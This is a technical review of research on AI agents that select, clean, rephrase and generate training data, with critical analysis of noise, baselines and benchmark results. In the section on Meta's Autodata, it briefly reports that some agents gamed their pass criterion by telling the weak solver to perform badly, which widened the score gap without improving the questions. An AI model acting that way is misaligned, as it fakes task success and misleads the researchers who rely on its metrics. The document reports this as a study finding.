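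The established methods did much worse. At 125 million parameters, the quality classifier from DCLM, an earlier open corpus, scored 0.9954, a perplexity filter 0.9605 and RegMix 0.9550. RegMix chooses topic proportions by fitting a regression to proxy runs, as the Olmo team did. All three were worse than random sampling at every size, so the agent could beat them without beating random sampling. The comparison with RegMix was also uneven, because RegMix had 128 proxy runs while each AutoData search had 800. According to *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), 128 runs is a quarter of RegMix's normal budget.

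The choice of held-out text probably explains much of this pattern. The text came from ClimbMix, so the best training set for predicting it should resemble ClimbMix, as a random sample does by construction. Any strong filter makes the selection less like ClimbMix. Fan and Jaggi's FineWeb test showed the same effect. A raw web crawl would give the agent more room to improve the data, but Meng and colleagues tested only ClimbMix.

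CORE avoids this problem because its questions do not come from the pool, but its scores are noisy. At 1.3 billion parameters, the rule found by searching on CORE scored 0.2727 and random sampling scored 0.2609, a difference of 0.0118. When Karpathy ran the same nanochat training command seven times, the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, a larger difference of 0.0165. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that none of AutoData's CORE gains was statistically significant. At 537 million parameters, random sampling scored higher than both rules.

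Every winning rule includes a random draw, so some of its lead may also come from luck in which documents were drawn. The four proxy runs for each rule use different training seeds but the same 880,000 documents, so they cannot measure this effect. Karpathy found that shuffling ClimbMix's files into another order could give slightly better results, even though the documents were supposedly in random order already.

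The rule searched on CORE has a step that may add only noise. It divides the candidates into about 3,800 blocks by their position in the corpus and gives a bonus to every document in a high-scoring block, on the assumption that good documents sit near one another. But nanochat's notes describe its copy of ClimbMix as fully shuffled. If the search used that copy, the blocks differ only by chance, and because the program rescales the block averages to vary as much as the documents' own scores, those chance differences count as much as quality. A person can find such a step by reading about twenty lines of code, but the search would not have removed it, because the rule still scored well.

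### Different agents, different rules

Meng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the 600 rules from the bits-per-byte searches, 200 from each agent. The agents had the same features and instructions but wrote characteristically different programs.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual way to combine features | Multiplying (86.5%) | Adding (96%) | Adding (85.5%) |
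| Usual way to select | Noisy tournament (91%) | Quota per group (87.5%) | Quota per group (87.5%) |
| Rules that use topic | 178 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 187 of 200 |
| Best rule's lead over random, in standard deviations | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Gemini's best rule takes 85% of its documents at random. For the rest, it sorts candidates into ten groups by length and picks those closest to an ideal profile of fairly low perplexity and high variety. Opus's best rule gives each combination of topic, format and length the same share it has in the pool. Within each group it samples at random, except that very short documents have about 60% of the normal odds of selection and repetitive, predictable ones have about a fifth.

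These differences may partly reflect how the search works. An agent that builds on its previous attempts can stay with an early idea for the rest of the search, and the comparison covers only one bits-per-byte search per agent. Repeated searches would show whether Gemini tends to ignore topics. Either way, three quite different rules produced similar scores, so a good score is weak evidence of which documents a rule favours. A developer who chooses an agent is also choosing, probably without knowing it, among different corpora with similar scores.

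Extra features also made little difference. On the part of the pool with content annotations, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with different sets of features. Random sampling scored 0.95181 bits per byte. The best rule using only length and n-gram variety scored 0.95043, and the best rule with all eight features scored 0.95048. Perplexity alone gave 0.95037.

The three content features from Gemini 3 Flash gave the lowest figure, 0.95021, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that richer annotations could help. But the standard deviation for random sampling was 0.00077, nearly three times the largest difference between any two feature sets. All the sets beat random sampling by about two standard deviations. If the standard deviation describes repeated random samples, the best of 20 would on average beat their mean by about 1.9 standard deviations. The experiment therefore gives little reason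 to pay for a language model to annotate the documents.

### Why small proxies are the weak point

An agent can try hundreds of rules only because each trial uses a very small model. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) states the assumption behind all such searches, which is that a mixture that does relatively well for a small model should also do relatively well for a larger one. AutoData's 1.3-billion-parameter runs used roughly 150 to 240 times as much compute as its small proxy models, depending on how one counts parameters.

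Proxies can work across gaps of this size. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained models on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. With smaller proxies, at a compute gap of 370 times, the relationship weakened on two question-answering tests.

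However, those ten datasets differed far more than AutoData's candidates do. Some came from a single source, such as Wikipedia. An agent refining a rule has to compare nearly identical corpora, so noise between runs on the same corpus can easily hide the difference. Magnusson and colleagues found that, at one billion parameters, the standard deviation between such runs could reach two percentage points on most tasks. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small model sizes, and none was more efficient than ranking the corpora at one size.

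AutoData also risks choosing a worse corpus because it trains every proxy with the same fixed settings, a practice Wang and colleagues criticise. In their experiments at standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and larger, separately tuned models was below 0.75, and on many kinds of text it was close to zero or negative. Choosing a corpus this way could leave the large model's validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available. AutoData could easily adopt their remedy, a very small learning rate, but nobody has shown that it can separate candidates as similar as AutoData's.

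Searching also makes the problem worse than it would be in a single comparison. Suppose that a rule's measured gain on the proxy is p = g + e, where g is the part that carries over to a large model and e is everything else, including luck and quirks of small models. Picking the highest p out of hundreds tends to pick a high e as well. If both parts follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, the expected gain that carries over is

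E[g | p] = p × Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e))

If g and e have the same standard deviation, half of the measured gain should carry over to the large model. If e has twice the standard deviation of g, only a fifth should. g varies very little among nearly identical corpora, so a longer search can keep raising the proxy score while barely improving the large model.

Larger effects are more likely to carry over to bigger models. In March 2026 Karpathy used an agent to search for improvements to nanochat's training code on a 12-layer model. The changes also worked on the 24-layer model, where they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. His proxy was larger than AutoData's eight-layer model, and the gain was big enough to distinguish from noise.

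*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that proxy experiments alone cannot establish whether a result will transfer, and that researchers must also test at a larger scale. For AutoData, one training run at 537 million parameters takes about 30 times the computation of a proxy run, or perhaps five GPU-hours. Retesting ten finalists would then take about 50 GPU-hours, well under half the time used by the original search. Researchers using this retest would have kept the rule searched on CORE, which looked poor at 125 million parameters but had an advantage at 537 million. They would also have chosen that rule for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the advantage disappeared. Even that model trained on only 5.84 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the Olmo 3 corpus.

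## Rewriting and generating the text itself

Weco AI's agent could keep or drop a document but not edit it. If a page contained a good explanation of the tides and three paragraphs of advertising, the agent had to keep both or drop both. A curating system that rewrites text can keep the explanation and delete the advertising, and one that generates text does not need the page. Both kinds of system put a model's own wording into the corpus, so a developer has to examine what the system changes as well as what it selects.

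### How DataEvolve revises its cleaning instructions

*AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes DataEvolve, a system that searches for prompts that tell a language model how to clean documents. Each prompt is about a page of plain English and covers one kind of document.

The raw text came from Nemotron-CC, a corpus that NVIDIA built from Common Crawl. Mi and colleagues took only the pages that a classifier had labelled as academic, in mathematics, computer science, medicine and other technical subjects. They split each subject into high and lower quality, which gave eight categories and 672 billion tokens in total. For each category the system ran 30 rounds, with a different OpenAI model in each of four roles:

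- **Observer** (GPT-4o-mini): reads 100 sampled documents and lists their faults, such as broken equations or leftover menus.
- **Strategy designer** (o4-mini): reads the list and writes a cleaning prompt. After the first round, it revises the best prompt so far.
- **Cleaner** (gpt-oss-120b): applies the prompt to 500 documents.
- **Judge** (GPT-5-mini): compares 50 cleaned documents with their originals and rates each pair from 1 to 10. The average is the prompt's score.

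Two databases carry information from one round to the next. The experience pool holds every fault the observer or the judge has found. The strategy pool holds every prompt with its score and the judge's comments on the faults the prompt missed and the instructions the cleaner followed inconsistently. After 30 rounds, the cleaner applied the highest-scoring prompt to the whole category.

The finished corpus, Darwin-CC, has 504 billion tokens. The high-quality categories lost a larger share of their text (33%) than the lower-quality ones (23%), and high-quality medicine lost the most (44%). The winning prompt for that category has eleven instructions. Most are uncontroversial, such as deleting page numbers and HTML tags, but one, which a model wrote, requires the cleaner to either delete medical claims that have no supporting reference or soften them with a word such as "may". Across 52 billion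 tokens, that could change how confidently the corpus states medical facts.

### A rating in place of a training run

Mi and colleagues wanted the prompt whose cleaned text would train the best model. Testing a single prompt that way would take thousands of GPU-hours, so they replaced the first of these objectives with the second:

s* = argmax_s Q(M_s)

s* = argmax_s S(D_s)

Here M_s is a model trained on text cleaned with prompt s, and Q is its benchmark score. D_s is a sample of documents cleaned with the same prompt, and S is the judge's average rating of them, based on whether the cleaning removed the faults, made the text read better and kept its meaning. No model trains on the text during the search.

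Each round therefore takes little compute, but a high rating shows only that the text looks clean to another language model. Curators have misjudged text by its appearance before. In FineWeb's experiments, text removed as duplicate trained a better model than the text that was kept. The ratings are also noisy because the judge sees new documents in every round, so the highest of 30 scores will partly reflect an easy sample.

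Mi and colleagues acknowledge the noise, but they doubt that small training runs would work much better. In their experiments, differences between prompts often appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and the prompts' rankings could reverse during training. If that is typical, Weco AI's ten-minute proxy runs have the same problem.

### Four tests carry the result

To check the finished corpus, Mi and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens each and tested them on 18 benchmarks. They also trained a model on text cleaned with lower-rated prompts from the strategy pool. One of the three outside comparisons was DCLM, the open corpus filtered with a quality classifier.

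| Average score (%) | Raw text | Lower-rated prompts | Darwin-CC | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 benchmarks | 40.17 | 41.20 | **44.13** | 42.42 |
| MMLU, CSQA, MedQA, MedMCQA | 25.86 | 27.39 | **41.62** | 25.43 |
| The other 14 | 44.26 | 45.15 | 44.85 | **47.28** |

The first row supports the published claims that Darwin-CC is better than raw text and DCLM, and that the ratings identify better prompts. The other two rows, calculated from the published scores, make both claims look weaker. Four benchmarks account for 63 of the 71 points that Darwin-CC gained over raw text across all 18 benchmarks. On the other 14, the lower-rated prompts scored slightly better on average than the higher-rated ones and beat them on 11, so the evidence that a high rating predicts a better model comes almost entirely from four benchmarks.

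All four tests are multiple-choice, so guessing would score 20% to 25%, and the models trained on raw text and on DCLM scored barely above that. Mi and colleagues think that cleaning helped the model memorise facts that clutter had obscured. This probably explains some of the gain, since scores on a harder set of science questions, ARC-Challenge, also rose by 5.80 points. But the largest gain, 18.80 points, was on CSQA, which covers everyday concepts, and academic web pages seem an unlikely source for those. The model may also have learned how to match a question to one of several listed answers, which would raise all four scores. Testing the same facts in another form could distinguish between the two explanations.

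Darwin-CC beat DCLM on 10 of the 18 benchmarks. DCLM was far ahead on some of the others, including TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where it scored 42.85% against Darwin-CC's 26.65%. Mi and colleagues concede that the comparison may not be entirely fair, because their pool was all academic and DCLM covers far more subjects. An academic pool has an advantage on medical exams, for example.

The models trained on the other two outside datasets, FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb, averaged 36.52% and 36.29%, but both scored under 1% on TriviaQA and under 8% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Scores that low suggest the models didn't answer in the expected format, and including them exaggerates Darwin-CC's lead. Excluding TriviaQA, BBH and a third test with similarly low scores reduces the lead over FineWeb-Edu from 7.6 points to 5.1.

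Mi and colleagues did not search the corpus for benchmark questions. They argue that cleaning the source text is unlikely to change how contaminated it is. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with raw text, but not of the comparison with DCLM, because academic medical pages may contain more exam questions than the general web.

### Cleaning removes a style of writing

DataEvolve's prompts ended up cleaning text rather than transforming it. They delete clutter, repair formatting and preserve material that matters in each subject, such as proofs, drug names and code. None of them turns pages into textbook chapters or lists of questions and answers. Mi and colleagues present this focus on cleaning as a discovery, and infer that systematic cleaning is enough to improve a corpus substantially.

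The search was unlikely to find anything else. The designer's standing instructions were to write "cleaning prompts" that preserve the original meaning, and to improve on the previous best prompt without radical changes, so a prompt that turned pages into dialogues would have violated them. The judge also penalized large deletions of real content.

Mi and colleagues also did not compare cleaning with transformation by training on both. All three outside corpora consist of filtered web text. They did measure how similar documents stayed to their originals, using a scale on which unrelated documents score 0.619. Cleaned documents scored 0.958, Wikipedia-style rewrites 0.937 and question-and-answer versions 0.882. By that measure, cleaning is much closer to Wikipedia-style rewriting than readers would expect from the term "cleaning".

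Cleaning a corpus with a language model may not save computation either, because the model has to read every token and write out every token it keeps. gpt-oss-120b uses about five billion of its parameters for each token, so cleaning the whole corpus with it took roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations. Training a three-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 0.9 × 10²². A developer could use the cleaned corpus to train many models, but cleaning it for a single model of this size would more than double the total computation.

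Training on Darwin-CC instead of raw text lowered scores on tests of everyday language. The HellaSwag score fell from 65.32% to 62.21%, a gap that appeared early in training and persisted. Mi and colleagues suggest that cleaning had stripped out colloquial language. Scores on tests of social and physical common sense fell by less than a point each.

Their own prompts support that explanation. The winning prompt for lower-quality mathematics includes instructions to remove slang, greetings and the author's asides, and to keep a formal tone. In a published medical example, the original page's advice to travellers reads "don't bathe or walk in bare feet in fresh water". The cleaned version advises them to avoid bathing or walking barefoot, which keeps the fact but loses the voice. The designer's rule worked against the observer's human-written instructions, which listed natural language in varied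 styles as a mark of quality. A judge that reads one page at a time is unlikely to detect the problem, since each page looks tidier and only the corpus as a whole becomes more uniform. If later systems clean text that earlier ones have already cleaned, such changes could add up.

### What rephrasing adds

Other developers deliberately transform text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common ways to rephrase a web page. One rewrites it in clear, well-organised prose like Wikipedia's, and the other turns it into a conversation of questions and answers. Either method can give a model several versions of the same facts.

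There is good evidence that rewriting helps, at least when the rewrites are varied and the source text is scarce. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compares a new set of rephrased documents with Nemotron-Synth, an earlier synthetic corpus. Models trained on the new set had average scores 3.1 points higher at one billion parameters, 2.0 at three billion and 2.6 at eight billion. The paper describes a company's own curation platform, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, it tests rewriting at three model sizes, while Mi and colleagues tested cleaning at one.

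A model can even benefit from training on its own rephrasings. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes an experiment by Kotha and colleagues in which a model wrote 840 million tokens of rephrased text. Training on a mixture of this and real text improved the same model by 16.6%. The gain came from getting more out of a small supply of real text, about 200 million tokens, and could be much smaller with trillions of tokens available.

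The rewriter has to be competent, but beyond that a better one may not help. In the same line of experiments, a one-billion-parameter Llama model produced rephrasings of little value, but larger rewriters stopped helping past a certain size. *BeyondWeb* likewise reports that a rephrasing model's quality does not predict the quality of the data it produces. Developers therefore can't choose a rewriter by its reputation, and should be cautious about choosing one by how good its output looks.

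The alternative is to train on the output, as *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) does. The study varied the prompt, the rewriting model, the source text and the text mixed in with it, trained a model on each version and compared benchmark scores. It then used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens, almost the same size as Darwin-CC. People designed the options, so this is less automated than DataEvolve, but the choice among them depended on the trained models' scores. An agent could design the options instead and choose among them in the same way.

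### Meta's Autodata makes questions of the right difficulty

Rephrasing keeps most of a document's content, whereas Meta's Autodata (unrelated to Weco AI's AutoData) uses the document to create a new exercise. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) test the method mainly on questions about computer science papers.

A main agent directs the work. A second model, the challenger, reads a paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme. After a quality check, two other models, a weak solver and a strong solver, try the question three times each. The weak solver, Qwen3.5-4B, is the model that will later train on the questions. The strong solver is a related model with about a hundred times as many parameters. A judge marks their answers, and the agent accepts the question only if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak solver averages below 50%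 and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise the agent explains what went wrong and asks the challenger for a new question from a different angle.

The loop widened the gap between the weak and strong solvers. When Meta's researchers simply prompted a model for questions, the weak solver scored 67.7% and the strong one 69.6%. With the loop, the scores were 45.8% and 77.2%. The filter was also strict. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and more than 10,000 papers yielded about 1,300 questions after a final check.

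They then trained the weak solver on each set of questions by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and is adjusted to make its better answers more likely. On a held-out set of the harder questions, the solver's score rose from 36.6% to 50.0% after training on the simply prompted questions and to 63.2% after training on Autodata's.

Harder questions were not always better for training. For legal documents, simple prompting produced questions so difficult that the weak solver often scored zero on nearly every attempt. This form of reinforcement learning relies on differences between attempts, so identical scores of zero provide no training signal. The agent made the questions easier, and the gap between the solvers narrowed from 55.8 points to 41.5. The trained four-billion-parameter model then scored 44.1% on a legal benchmark, above the 40.4% of the much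 larger strong solver, which had no such training.

Autodata's questions produced a small gain on scientific problems, raising the average on an outside benchmark by 1.04 points, compared with 0.67 for an older synthetic set. Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers within the limit of 65,536 tokens. Kulikov and colleagues found that 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right on their own test questions had previously been cut off at that limit.

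Meta also describes training the data-making agent itself by changing its prompts but not its weights. One model reads failed attempts and diagnoses the problem, then a coding agent edits the instructions, and the system keeps the edit if more questions pass, meaning that they separate the two solvers. Over 233 attempts, the pass rate rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. Meta's earlier post on Autodata (April 2026) reported a rise from 12.8% to 42.4% for a search of the same length, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the test conditions. Kulikov and colleagues report no model trained on the improved agent's questions, so it is unclear whether those questions make better training data.

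Some of the edits fixed simple errors, such as marks in a format that the scoring program could not read. Another edit required questions that nobody could answer without reading the paper. This makes questions hard for the weak solver but could also favor trivia, and Kulikov and colleagues did find questions tied too closely to particular experimental numbers. Some agents also told the weak solver to perform badly, which widens the gap without improving the question. The researchers responded by restricting what the agents could do.

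These experiments all trained a model that had already finished pretraining, using sets of 1,300 to 18,000 examples. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, 1,300 questions come to 1.3 million tokens, while Olmo 3's midtraining alone used 100 billion. Autodata's procedure takes too much compute to produce most of a corpus. It could plausibly supply a small part of the midtraining data, where developers already include exercises, but someone would have to test that.

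### Learning from programs instead of text

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use no source documents in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. Two models start with random parameters. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

The programs are written in a minimal language in which any string of symbols will run. For example, the program +[.++] adds one to a memory cell that starts at zero, then repeatedly prints the value and adds two, so it outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Longer programs can produce more complicated patterns, and in principle the language can express any computation.

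The difficulty is deciding which programs are worth learning from. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but random bytes are the hardest of all and teach nothing. They settled on this reward:

r = | ∇L(y) · P(θ_past − θ_now) |

Here ∇L(y) is the learner's gradient on the output y. The term in brackets is the difference between the learner's parameters halfway back through training and its current ones. P rescales each parameter as the optimiser does. The reward is high when training on y would continue the changes already under way in the learner's parameters.

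Suppose that the learner has two parameters, P changes nothing and the difference is (4, 1). A useful sequence with a gradient of (0.5, 0) gets a reward of 2.0. A sequence that the learner has mastered might have a gradient of (0.01, 0) and get 0.04. Noise might have a gradient of (0.1, −0.4) and get zero, because the two parts cancel. DataRater uses a similar product, but it compares each document with held-out text that people chose, whereas this method uses the learner's own history.

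By round 512, the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million randomly written programs. The learner also improved at predicting English, images, speech, melodies and DNA, though it had trained on none of them. Its error fell smoothly as Cowsik and colleagues used more compute. After seeing a few examples, the learner could reverse a string or add two numbers without further training.

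It is less clear how much of this came from the reward. In tests with one-million-parameter models, the learner scored 7.75 bits per byte on English text with random programs, barely better than the 8 bits of pure guessing, and 5.34 with the full system. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among programs, the learner still reached 5.96, about three quarters of the improvement. On images, it kept only a little over a third of the improvement after shuffling.

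Cowsik and colleagues also tried a simpler method than self-play, training learners on strings from random artificial grammars, which have the nested structure of sentences but no meaning. These learners predicted text and code better than the self-play ones did, but were worse on images, music and speech. A developer of language models would therefore get more from the hand-designed grammars than from self-play, at least at this scale.

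To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues propose that a model's error depends on two kinds of data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/D_cᵝ + C/D_uᵞ

N is the size of the model and E is the error that training cannot remove. D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts about the particular world that the text describes. D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, that appears in many kinds of data. Self-play can increase D_u but leaves D_c at zero, so it cannot teach a model facts such as when high tide is or who wrote *Hamlet*. Rephrasing mostly helps a model extract more of the D_c already in its sources. The formula is a proposal that fits the results, and nobody has measured the two quantities separately.

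"Zero data" also needs a qualification, because Cowsik and colleagues chose learning rates and other settings by checking the models' error on web text and DNA, although no natural text changed the models' parameters. In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* (2026), Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, claims that it disproved the assumption that a model needs enormous amounts of real-world data to learn anything useful. He also calls it a proof of concept with small models. The largest had under 25 million parameters.

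The most practical use of self-play would be as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with a 24.4-million-parameter model, which then learned faster from text, images and sound than a model with random parameters. On recordings of everyday sounds, it converged after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, but the difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training. The comparison also excludes the self-play itself, which ran for up to 34 billion tokens, nearly 200 times the number saved on the sound recordings. A developer could reuse the same starting model many times, but would first need evidence that the advantage persists in a model large enough to be useful.

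## Finding sources and running the whole loop

People chose the raw text for most of the corpora described so far. The Olmo team picked its Common Crawl snapshots, and Weco AI's agent could select documents only from ClimbMix. In 2026 several groups gave agents more of the work, in experiments where an agent builds a training set, sometimes from sources it found itself, then trains a model on it, reads the scores and tries again.

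Nearly all of these experiments concern fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model. They show fairly well how agents behave in such a loop, but are much weaker evidence of how much an agent could improve a pretraining corpus.

### Searching a dataset hub

The Hugging Face Hub is a website where anyone can publish a dataset, usually with a descriptive page called a card. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use the Hub to improve a model in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance at the same time.

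The agent has three operations. SEARCH sends keywords and tags to the Hub and returns matching datasets with their cards. SELECT picks the datasets, or parts of them, that look useful. PULL downloads them. The agent can then read individual entries and add some to a training pool, recording the source of each and the reason for including it. The pool may not contain entries that closely resemble the test questions.

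Each run has five rounds. In each round, a training program fine-tunes the model on up to 15 million tokens from the pool, and the agent receives the scores and the model's answers on one set of tests. The agent then revises a short list of principles about what data to look for and searches again. The final scores come from a second set of tests that the agent never sees, although in four of the five subjects both sets come from the same benchmark.

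The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, raised the hidden-test average by 2.3 percentage points across three base models. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6 points, and a third agent lowered it by 0.3. The largest single gain was in medicine, where one model rose from 23.65% to 38.46%. Before training, that model had often failed to end its answers properly, so some of the gain may reflect better formatting rather than more medical knowledge.

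In all nine combinations of agent and base model, the final model scored lower on the hidden mathematics test than the model did before any training, in one case by more than 16 points. This happened even though the agents could see their mathematics scores on the visible test after every round. In seven of the nine combinations, the average visible score peaked before the last round, so a developer who kept the final model would usually have kept a worse one than an earlier round had produced.

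Different agents also found different data. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of datasets that both used by the number that at least one used. The overlap was 0.24 for runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. If each run had used 20 datasets, that would mean about eight shared datasets for the same agent and two or three for different agents. The choice of agent therefore partly determines the model's training data, as with Weco AI's selection rules.

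Finding pages for a pretraining corpus is harder than searching a hub of dataset cards, because nobody has collected and labelled the pages in advance. Skill at searching a hub is therefore little evidence that a model can do this task. A web crawler keeps a queue of unvisited links and has to choose among them before it can read the pages. In model-guided crawling, a scoring model orders this queue. It could, for example, rate the pages that contain each link, on the assumption that good pages tend to link to other good pages. This could save a lot of downloading, but it also makes the scorer's mistakes harder to correct, because a developer can rerun a filter on stored text but not on pages the crawler never fetched.

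### Curation-Bench and its main number

Curation-Bench, which Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, takes away the search for sources and keeps everything else fixed except the selection. In the main task, the agent chooses 10,000 training examples from LLaVA-665K, a public collection of about 665,000 conversations, most of them about images. A fixed program then trains LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, for one pass over the chosen examples. The score of a selection policy π is

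S(π) = E( T( M₀, π(D) ) ), with |π(D)| ≤ B

Here D is the pool, B is the limit of 10,000 examples, M₀ is the starting model, T is the training recipe and E is the average over eight benchmarks. The agent can change only π. It works in an ordinary terminal, where it can inspect the pool and write scripts, and it gets ten attempts per session.

Each selection must pass a contamination check before training starts. The check compares questions and answers with benchmark items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and looks for exact copies and for near-copies that share most of their eight-word sequences. It blocks a selection only if the rate of exact copies reaches 10% or that of near-copies reaches 20%, and it gives a warning at half those levels. If these rates refer to the share of a benchmark's questions, an agent could include 99 of the 1,000 questions in OCRBench, a test of reading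 text in images, and still go ahead.

For every attempt, the system saves the script, the list of selected examples, the result of the check, the scores and the agent's notes. A reviewer can therefore see how the agent reached its final policy and how well that policy scored.

Before training, the model scored 28.8. Training on the whole pool raised this to 37.1, and training on the 10,000 examples chosen by Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, raised it to 33.7. The share of the full gain that the agent's selection achieved is

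(33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8) = 4.9 / 8.3 ≈ 59%

The agent used 10,000 of 665,298 examples, or 1.5% of the pool. Random selections of the same size scored 31.9 on average, achieving 37% of the full gain, so much of the benefit did not depend on the agent's choices.

Even that average is too low a baseline, because the agent's 33.7 is the mean of the best scores from several sessions of ten attempts each. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best of ten should score about 31.9 + 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 32.4. The best of Kang and colleagues' ten random selections scored 32.5, achieving 45% of the full gain. The agent therefore added about 1.2 points beyond that, or 14% of the full gain.

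That is still a useful improvement, since a random selection needed 100,000 examples to reach 33.7, ten times as many as the agent used. But the margin depends on the task. The agent beat its random baseline by only 0.4 points with two other image-and-text models and a different pool.

The comparison with published methods also needs care. Two selection methods designed for this kind of data, ICONS and ARDS, scored 33.3 and 33.2, but Kang and colleagues tested them on 10,000 examples sampled at random from larger sets the methods had already selected. They ran LESS, which estimates how much each training example would help on the target tests, from scratch on this task. It scored 33.6, an average of three runs rather than the best of them, and its selection step used about as much compute as ten agent attempts. With equal compute, the agent roughly matched a good existing method, without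 anyone having to adapt the method to the task by hand.

### Agents run experiments better than they design them

The agents did the practical work reliably but were not as good at deciding what to try. Fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashed, not counting crashes caused by outside problems such as hardware faults.

One Claude Code session is typical. It began with a random selection that scored 32.38. The agent's first script dropped conversations without images and took more examples that involve reading text in a picture, which raised the score to 33.06. The second script preferred long answers and did slightly worse. The other eight scripts only changed how many examples came from each source. The best of these scored 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74, and the agent kept each one as an improvement on the last. The rise from 33.63 to 33.74 is about a third of the standard deviation in scores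 between random selections, so the last two gains could easily be noise.

Kang and colleagues had a language model label every attempt, and tried four ways to get the agent to explore more widely. Two were optional aids: a list of possible strategies and a library of research paper summaries. The other two were mandatory. Under "self-research", the agent had to write down an observation and a hypothesis, supported by evidence, before each attempt. Under "adapt papers", it had to choose a published method, explain why it suited the task and implement a version of it, rotating between types of method.

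| Condition | Attempts that tried a new type of policy | Attempts backed by evidence | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 27% | 57% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| List of strategies | 43% | 51% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Paper summaries | 38% | 70% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Self-research (binding) | 34% | 91% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Adapt papers (binding) | 67% | 100% | **34.0** | **34.9** |

The optional aids changed the agent's plans more than its code. The agent would mention an ambitious method in its notes and then adjust the source proportions again.

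The self-research rule made the agent cite evidence almost every time, but its scores fell. An agent can cite evidence and still misinterpret it. In one session, scores on MMMU, a set of college exam questions, swung between 26.0 and 35.6. The agent explained the swings from single runs, blaming one source of examples for a drop and later another. It once redrew its best mixture so far with a different random seed to see how much scores varied by chance, but it never repeated a selection that had lowered the MMMU score.

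The best score, 34.86, came from a session under the adapt-papers rule. Its first five methods scored below the random selection. On the sixth attempt, the agent measured how badly the starting model predicted each of 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 it predicted worst, which scored 33.71. Three attempts later, it also dropped examples whose answers were in the worst-predicted 5%, on the theory that many of these were broken. That raised the score to 34.86, above the 34.5 that ICONS achieved with 100,000 examples. Without the rule, the agent would probably have abandoned this approach after the early failures.

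However, other sessions under the same rule scored as low as 32.6. The average was only 0.3 points higher than without guidance, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. People also supplied the rule and the collection of papers, so the experiment shows that an agent can adapt known methods when told to, but not that it will find new ones.

Average results also kept improving, without a clear plateau, when Kang and colleagues extended the search from 10 attempts to 50. Under the adapt-papers rule, the best score had already appeared within the first 10 attempts, and the extra attempts mainly improved the weaker sessions. The best of 50 random selections should beat the best of 10 by about 0.2 points through chance alone, so a longer search needs to be compared with a stronger random baseline.

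In another experiment, the agent could also rewrite the examples it selected. After ten attempts, the score was 34.1 when Qwen3.5-9B did the rewriting and 32.8 when Gemma3-4B did. This difference is slightly larger than the agent's margin over the best random selection in the main task.

### A vendor's answer to shallow search

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports the same habit of making small local changes and offers a product to correct it. DatologyAI's *DataSmith* (2026) describes a harness, the software that gives a language model its tools, memory and working instructions. One agent coordinates the work, while others look for datasets, study the trained model's mistakes, generate new examples and decide what to try next. The harness records past experiments in a tree to keep track of what has already failed.

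The company tested DataSmith on its own benchmark, CurateBench. The agent chooses data for a fixed training run of 367 million tokens and can submit up to 20 datasets. The resulting model is tested on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and software tool use. Four language models each chose data for three base models, once in Claude Code and once in DataSmith, for a total of 12 matched comparisons. In each comparison, both had access to the same curation software.

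DataSmith won all 12 comparisons with Claude Code, by an average of 5.1 points. The vendor made this measurement itself, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it, but 12 wins out of 12 are hard to attribute to luck. In nine of the 12 Claude Code runs, the agent brought in no new data, although it was free to search the internet. DataSmith's agents tried 6.6 times as many new datasets and used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a better-organised search from the benefit of doing more work.

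DatologyAI also claims that its best run on one model, SmolLM3-3B, beat the official instruction-tuned version by three points with about 1/200 as many training tokens. The comparison used the same four tests that guided DataSmith's search, whereas the official version also had to be good at many other things. The company says the run used 734 million training tokens, twice what its fixed recipe allows, and does not explain the difference.

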